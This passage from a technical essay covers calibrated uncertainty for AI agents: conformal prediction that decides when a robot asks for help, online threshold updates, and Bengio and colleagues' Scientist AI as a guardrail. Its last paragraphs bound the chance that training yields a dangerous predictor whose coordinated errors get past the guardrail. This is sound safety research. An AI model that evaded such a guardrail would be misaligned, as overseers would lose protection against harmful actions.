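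### Calibrating when to ask

Conformal prediction needs neither a posterior nor a list of models. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Allen Ren and others, applied it to robots whose language model chooses the next action from a few options. The method has three steps:

1. Collect $n$ situations in which the right option is known. In each, compute a score, which is one minus the probability that the language model gives to the right option.
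2. Sort the scores and take the one at rank $(n+1)(1-\eta)$, rounded up, as the threshold. Here $\eta$ is the acceptable error rate.
3. In a new situation, keep every option whose score is at or below the threshold. If exactly one option remains, act on it; otherwise ask.

With 399 situations and $\eta=0.05$, the threshold is the 380th lowest score. If the new situation is exchangeable with the others, meaning that all orderings of the 400 situations are equally likely, then the score of its right option is equally likely to have any of the 400 ranks. It is therefore among the lowest 380 at least 95% of the time, and in those cases the robot either takes the right action or asks a person who can pick it. For tasks with several steps, Ren and others calibrate on whole tasks, so the guarantee covers the entire sequence.

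This argument holds even if the language model's probabilities are badly wrong. Bad probabilities only leave more options on the list, which leads to more queries.

The guarantee resembles containment but holds only on average. If icy ramps make up 4% of situations, the robot could be wrong in all of them and still meet a 5% error rate. Rina Barber and others proved in 2021 that, without further assumptions, a method can guarantee coverage in each individual situation only if its lists are too long to be useful. Very low error rates also require huge calibration sets. When $n$ is below $1/\eta-1$, the required rank exceeds $n$, and the robot has to ask every time. To match the travel agency's bound of $5\times10^{-9}$, it would need about 200 million examples.

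The guarantee does not limit how often the agent queries. With a fixed network and threshold, the query rate depends on how often situations are ambiguous for that network, and it need not fall over time. Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for an agent, because its actions help determine which situations it meets next.

### When conditions change

Online versions of conformal prediction drop exchangeability and adjust the threshold $q_t$ after every step. In a simple version of the rule that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021,

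$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\gamma\,(\text{err}_t-\eta)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the list omitted the right option and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. An omission raises the threshold, which lengthens later lists. For scores between 0 and 1, the threshold can never drift far outside that range, because above it no omission is possible and below it every step is one. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ steps therefore gives

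$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\eta\right|\le\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose. With $\gamma=0.05$, $\eta=0.01$ and 10,000 steps, the error rate must lie between 0.8% and 1.2%.

That is still about 100 errors, and the rule corrects its threshold only after making them. Suppose the threshold has settled at 0.3 on dry ramps, and then every ramp freezes and the right option has a score of 0.9. Each omission raises the threshold by 0.0495, so the list omits the right option 13 times in a row. If a single fall destroys the robot, a guarantee about the long-run average does not protect it.

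The rule also requires the right option at every step, but an imitator learns it only by asking. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), by Michelle Zhao and others, extends the method to intermittent answers by modelling how likely each answer is to arrive. If the robot never asked in some kind of situation, it would get no answers there with which to correct its threshold. Asking at random with a fixed minimum probability would solve this, but then the query rate could never fall to zero.

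### More varied samples

The remaining option is to make the posterior more accurate. Sommer and Rügamer reported that samplers now need much less computation, and Kim and colleagues explain how replacing each parameter matrix $W$ with a product $PVQ$, and updating all three factors, makes the samples more varied. Small changes in the factors multiply together, which rescales the steps that the sampler takes through the space of $W$. After sampling, the factors are multiplied back into a single matrix, so predictions take no more computation than before. With three factors, training needs about 22% more parameters for the common $3\times3$ image filters.

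Kim and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the distance between successive samples rises with the number of factors, but the sampler may not move farther when the limit is higher. The main evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers, where the method gave better uncertainty estimates than standard samplers. A designer would also have to check which posterior the samples come from, because a Gaussian prior on the three factors does not give a Gaussian prior on their product.

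Better samples help with limited querying, because an accurate sampler seldom returns models that the data have ruled out. They help much less with containment, because even perfect samples rarely include an unlikely model.

### One network that writes hypotheses

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI that uses a posterior over hypotheses about the world instead of one over network parameters. One network samples hypotheses, written as logical statements in ordinary or formal language, in proportion to their posterior weight. A second network uses these hypotheses to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to explain and predict rather than pursue goals, and could serve as a guardrail for other agents.

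Bengio and colleagues prefer this alternative to a posterior over parameters, arguing that describing how the world works usually takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. A shorter description can have a larger prior weight $w$ in the query theorems. A page of 2,500 characters is 20,000 bits, so a prior that halves with each bit gives it a weight of about $10^{-6{,}000}$. A single setting of the million-parameter network considered earlier has a far smaller weight, $10^{-4{,}816{,}480}$. Bengio and colleagues also consider conventional sampling slow and inaccurate, because samplers have trouble moving between separate peaks of the posterior. A trained generator might use patterns among the peaks it has found to predict where others are.

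They suggest training the generator as a GFlowNet, a network that learns to produce objects in proportion to a given score. Here the score is the prior weight times the likelihood, $w(\nu)\,\nu(D)$. If there is only one order in which to write a hypothesis, a standard training loss is

$$\Big(\log Z+\log q(\nu)-\log\left[w(\nu)\,\nu(D)\right]\Big)^2$$

where $q(\nu)$ is the probability that the generator writes $\nu$, and $Z$ is a number learned along with it. If the loss is zero for every hypothesis, $q$ is the exact posterior and $Z$ is the denominator in Bayes' rule. Developers can compute this loss on hypotheses that the generator itself invents, so training does not run out of examples. Bengio and colleagues conclude that more computing power brings the answers closer to a single correct target.

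Unlike an ensemble, such a generator allows a partial check on its own error. Suppose developers add up $w(\nu)\,\nu(D)$ over all the hypotheses found so far and call the total $Z_{\text{found}}$. The true denominator is at least this large, so for any hypothesis that someone can name,

$$\frac{q(\nu)}{p(\nu)}\ \ge\ \frac{q(\nu)\,Z_{\text{found}}}{w(\nu)\,\nu(D)}$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on $c$, the fraction of that hypothesis's exact weight that the approximation keeps. Containment depends on the value of $c$ for the true model, but the check works only for hypotheses that someone has thought of.

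The generator could also search for danger directly. In the exploding-bandit paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at low temperature to find a cautious but plausible theory. Suppose a theory of weight $10^{-6}$ predicts certain harm from an action, while all the others give harm a probability of $10^{-6}$. If the training score also includes the predicted probability of harm, the generator samples the first theory half the time. Two draws then have a 75% chance of finding it, whereas ordinary posterior sampling would need more than a million draws for the same chance. This works only if training succeeds on the new score, which changes with each new action.

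### An approximation with unknown error

The generator is itself a neural network with finite training, so we again have to ask how wrong it is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss whole peaks of the posterior. They compare training to mapping all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where only visiting every spot could guarantee that none was missed. They propose giving the system every existing scientific theory as a candidate and putting confidence intervals around its answers to allow for limited computation. Known theories would cover some peaks, but if an interval is based only on the peaks already found, we can learn little from it about the others.

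Computing the likelihood of a detailed theory can also be intractable, in which case the second network has to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues expect these estimates to be too low for theories that require a lot of computation. They see a benefit in this because it favors workable approximations, such as the chemical rules that chemists use instead of quantum mechanics. For containment, however, it systematically biases the estimates against the true model whenever that model requires a lot of computation.

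As of 2025, researchers had used these methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks far smaller than the leading models. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists applications to molecules, causal structures, evolutionary trees and the fine-tuning of language models, among others. Measuring the error requires problems with a known posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) introduces the ProteinWorld environment and uses the KL divergence to measure how far a language model's beliefs are from those of an exact Bayesian reasoner. This divergence can be small even when an approximation gives the true model almost no probability.

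The latest formal treatment, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), requires a training objective whose only minimum is the exact posterior. It assumes, but does not prove, that with more training the predictor approaches that posterior on nearly all the questions it will face. Under this assumption, unjustified confidence becomes rare as training continues. For example, the share of questions to which the predictor gives a probability below 1% when the posterior gives more than 2% tends to zero. After any finite amount of training, the predictor may still answer some rare questions overconfidently, and the paper leaves quantifying the error from limited computation to future work.

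This predictor reports an average over hypotheses, not the worst case. An average can still limit the true risk, because the true model contributes to it. If the true model has posterior weight $p(\mu)$ and gives an action a probability $h$ of harm, the average is at least $p(\mu)\,h$. Since $p(\mu)$ stays above $\delta w$ forever with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$h\le\frac{\text{average probability of harm}}{\delta\,w}$$

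The exploding-bandit paper contains a closely related bound, with a warning that it can exceed one. With $w=10^{-6}$ and $\delta=0.01$, a guardrail that relied on this bound to keep the true risk below 1% would have to reject any action with an average above $10^{-10}$. The predictor's error would have to be even smaller, and nobody has shown that a large network can be that accurate.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, and this bound applies before convergence. It covers harms that can get past the guardrail only through many coordinated errors or very large ones. The bound depends on how rare dangerous predictors are among those with a similar training loss, and on training not favoring them. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, such as a robot taking the stairs because its generator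 never produced the hypothesis that its wheels are fragile.
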